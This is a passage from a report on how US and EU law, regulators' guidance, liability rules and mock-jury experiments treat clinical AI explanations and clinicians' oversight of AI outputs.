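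The JAMA article makes a reasonable case against asking doctors to approve every output of a very accurate system. It does not show that such systems exist for most of medicine, and the AMA is defending more than accuracy. A physician could stop reviewing individual outputs and still examine the patient when something seems wrong, explain a diagnosis, and answer for the plan of care.

The dispute has since moved beyond hospitals. Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, recommended AI in late September as a source of second opinions "much better informed than any doctor in the country". When a patient photographs his own mole and asks a chatbot about it, no clinician is involved. If he believes a wrong answer, the only other parties who could be responsible are the companies behind the answer and the explanation.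 As epocrates notes in its summary of the JAMA article, regulation and liability are still based on the assumption that a human is supervising.

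## Laws, regulators' guidance and experiments on liability

Both US and European law rely on clinicians to catch an AI system's mistakes. In the United States, some software is not regulated as a medical device if a clinician can review the reasons for its advice. In the European Union, makers of AI medical devices will have to design them to allow human oversight. If a patient is harmed anyway, a court may have to decide whether the clinician should have noticed the error.

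### When decision support is not a medical device in the US

Congress changed the law in 2016 to exclude some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. Under the U.S. Code, the software must meet four conditions, which the FDA calls criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
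2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

Because of the first criterion, no explanation, including a heat map, can exempt software that reads mammograms, CT scans or photographs of moles. The fourth criterion matters mainly for risk scores based on patients' records and for LLMs that read clinical notes.

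In nonbinding guidance from January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets the criteria. It recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users, patients and inputs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

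One of the guidance's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. The program still fails the fourth criterion. Clinicians can't tell which parts of the record it uses or whether the maker tested it on separate data. They also can't tell which variables most influenced a recommendation, the only one of these gaps that a SHAP chart would address.

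The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device, however good its explanations are, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance says that a program predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device, but an official said at the FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that not every warning about the next 24 hours makes software a device.

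The third criterion favours software that offers a list of options over software that gives one answer, although Spitzer and colleagues' radiology experiment does not support the idea that lists are safer. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The guidance provides examples but no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate.

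### Whether an explanation shows the basis of a recommendation

The "basis" of a recommendation can mean its clinical grounds, such as a guideline and the patient's test results, or how the software produced it. These are the same for a program that applies a published guideline, but they can differ for a machine-learning model, where a post-hoc explanation may offer good clinical grounds that did not affect the output.

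The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but most of its recommendations concern sources, inputs and test results. This is workable because a doctor can check a cited guideline and a potassium level without knowing how an LLM works. At the town hall, the official said that LLM software may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. He referred makers to the guidance and gave no separate test for LLMs.

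Checking the reasons an explanation gives does not reveal causes that it leaves out. In Afolabi and colleagues' tests, for example, LLMs followed misleading hints but often did not mention them. Lack and colleagues argue that no kind of post-hoc explanation has been conclusively shown to reliably reveal how a model reached its output.

Clinicians may also skip the review. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. Doctors have stronger reasons to check, but checking does not always help. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

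The FDA's examples of acceptable software assume that users have enough time and training to assess the evidence. Yet in the study by Qazi and colleagues, trained physicians were still misled by some planted errors. These results suggest that letting clinicians review advice does little to keep them from relying on it.

The law concerns what the maker intends and does not require proof that clinicians actually review anything, so a program could qualify even if many users accepted its advice without reviewing it. The FDA discusses automation bias, including the failure to act because software gave no prompt, and says that some makers may need to run usability tests, but it recommends no particular test. A useful test would include deliberately wrong recommendations and compare how often clinicians accepted them with and without the explanation.

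The US health secretary can bring excluded software back under device rules after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In making that finding, the secretary must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice.

### Transparency and human oversight in the EU

European law has no equivalent exemption for software that explains its outputs. Under the EU's medical device rules, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs assessment by an outside body. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes such software as high-risk if it uses AI. Three of the Act's articles directly concern how clinicians interpret outputs.

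| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The maker | Make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and supply instructions covering its accuracy, limitations and known risks |
| 14 | The maker | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it |
| 26 | The hospital or other organisation using it | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

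Article 13 does not require an explanation with every output. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker could meet much of the duty with clear information about error rates and the patients in its test data, which would be more useful to many clinicians than a heat map.

The duty on automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. But awareness alone may not achieve much. Qazi and colleagues' later trial suggests that a warning on each recommendation helps more, and Article 14 allows makers to add one. The article does not specifically address the opposite error, rejecting good advice, which was more common in the Kenyan trial.

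Makers and hospitals have more time to prepare than the original Act allowed. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices

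The July law did not free medical devices from the duties of the high-risk regime. A separate proposal that the European Commission made in December 2025 might still do so, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but it does not cover most medical devices. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III. A program that detects cancer on a mammogram is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it. The patient therefore has no right under Article 86 to an explanation if a radiologist relies on the program.

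Annex III does list some health AI, namely systems that evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances or triage emergency patients, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. The Danish system that listened for cardiac arrests in emergency calls is an example of the first kind. A patient ranked too low by such a system might have a right to an explanation, while a patient whose cancer an AI missed would not, though there is no obvious medical reason for the difference.

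Even where the right applies, the hospital has to explain only the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It could do this without a faithful account of the model, by stating that a nurse saw a low risk score, found no warning signs and asked the patient to wait.

Patients may also turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and people subject to them can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that because a clinician normally makes the final decision, the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation.

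A 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court may narrow that gap. The court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that the same is true of a risk score that clinicians almost always follow. A hospital would reply that its doctors examine patients and sometimes disagree with the score, and the hospital's override records would then become evidence.

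### Product liability when several companies supply the software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to compensate people injured by defective products, whether or not the manufacturers were careless. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while older rules continue to apply to earlier products.

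The directive directly addresses software that combines components from several makers. Suppose one company makes the mole classifier described earlier, another supplies the LLM that writes the reasons, and a third combines them and sells the system. If the combined system is defective, the patient can claim against the third company. He can also claim against the maker of a component if that component was defective and caused the system's defect. When two companies are liable for the same injury, he can recover the full amount from either, and they must divide the cost between themselves. This avoids much of the problem of six parties blaming one another.

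A component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the combined product. In the mole case, the LLM wrote a one-sided argument because its instructions were to justify the label. Its supplier could therefore say that whoever designed the system around those instructions was at fault.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its presentation and instructions. One wrong output does not prove a defect, and a classifier that makes no more errors than its maker stated may meet this standard. A system that presents a one-sided argument as if it were the classifier's reasoning seems more open to challenge, though courts will have to decide this. The patient's scar would count as an injury, but his two weeks of fear would count only if they caused medically recognised psychological harm.

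Patients rarely know enough about a model to prove that it was defective. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's duties on transparency or oversight could lead a court to presume a defect on this basis.

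The directive does not cover a doctor's own negligence, which each country's law still governs. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposal for common EU rules on fault and AI.

### The reasonable physician

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must generally show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have given in similar circumstances, and that this caused an injury. The details vary by state, and expert witnesses usually tell the court what competent care would have been. Under English law, the test is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion stands up to logical analysis.

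Neither test makes a doctor liable just for being wrong. But an AI output creates a record of what she could have done differently, and she can be blamed in two opposite situations.

| | AI output right | AI output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | The patient gets the right care | A lawyer may ask why she didn't check it |
| Doctor rejects it | A lawyer may ask why she ignored the warning | The patient gets the right care |

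When the doctor decides, she does not know which column her case falls in. Most flags from the screening system at the start of the report are false, so she could reasonably dismiss one after a careful look. But if the patient later turns out to have cancer, the jury will see one flag and one missed cancer, and will not know about the false alarms unless someone mentions them.

An explanation can help or harm the doctor's case. If a heat map highlighted a chest drain and she still accepted the AI's diagnosis of a collapsed lung, a lawyer could argue that the warning was on her screen. If the explanation was plausible but misrepresented how the software reached its answer, she could say that a competent colleague would also have believed it, which would shift attention to the software's maker.

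The standard of care may also change. If most doctors in a specialty come to use an accurate system, a court may eventually ask why a doctor worked without it. Until then, a doctor's best protection is probably to record why she accepted or rejected an important output. That note would show what she knew before the outcome was clear.

### What mock jurors decided

Experiments suggest that people judge doctors more harshly for rejecting a correct AI output than for making the same mistake as an AI system. In a 2025 NEJM AI study, Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults a written case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions. In three of them, the radiologist had worked without AI, with an AI system that also missed the abnormality, or with one that found it. The other two also gave the AI system's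 error rates.

AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells such systems, reports that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that radiologists could be worse off legally if they miss something the AI correctly found than if they miss it without AI. A hospital that buys an accurate system may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk when they overrule it, even if they miss fewer cancers overall.

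AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that information about error rates made participants more lenient. They saw the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, and the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged patients who have the disease. For the screening system above, these rates are 68% and 0.6%.

A high false discovery rate makes it easier to understand why a radiologist dismissed a flag. A low false omission rate helps a radiologist who missed the same cancer as the AI, because it suggests that the case was unusually hard. The figures could also hurt a defendant. If only 5% of a system's flags were false, a patient's lawyer would want to tell the jury that when the radiologist had dismissed a flag.

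The order of work also affects how people judge liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* is a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Participants considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point difference is roughly 11 to 33 points.

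The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the second reading did not help the patient. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the researchers did not study why participants responded as they did. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign of care. A hospital that required two readings of every scan to lower perceived liability would lose some of the time that AI support saves, and it should first find out whether the second reading catches more disease.

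These experiments cannot predict verdicts. Participants read a short case and answered alone, with no money to award and no doctor in front of them. A real jury hears expert witnesses from both sides, receives instructions from a judge and deliberates. Many claims are settled or dismissed before they reach a jury, and in much of Europe judges decide them.

The scenarios covered only missed disease, so they offer little evidence about how people would judge a doctor who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery. The five versions in the 2025 study varied what the AI found and what participants knew about its errors, but not how it explained its findings. A jury might still forgive a doctor misled by a convincing explanation, or blame her more for ignoring one.

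### Courts and explanations of automated decisions

Some of the best-known rulings on such explanations come from outside medicine. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on how much a company had to explain to an Austrian customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

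That is a counterfactual explanation, and requiring the principles "actually applied" comes close to legally requiring that explanations be faithful. A justification from a second program that had seen only the result would probably not meet this requirement. But the ruling concerns automated decisions under the GDPR, so a hospital could again reply that a doctor made the decision.

In the US, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was less demanding. In 2016, it allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, the program that Rudin criticises, when sentencing a man, although the program's maker kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and said that the score must not determine the sentence. Like the FDA's fourth criterion, the ruling depends on a professional using the output without relying on it too heavily, which written warnings do not guarantee.
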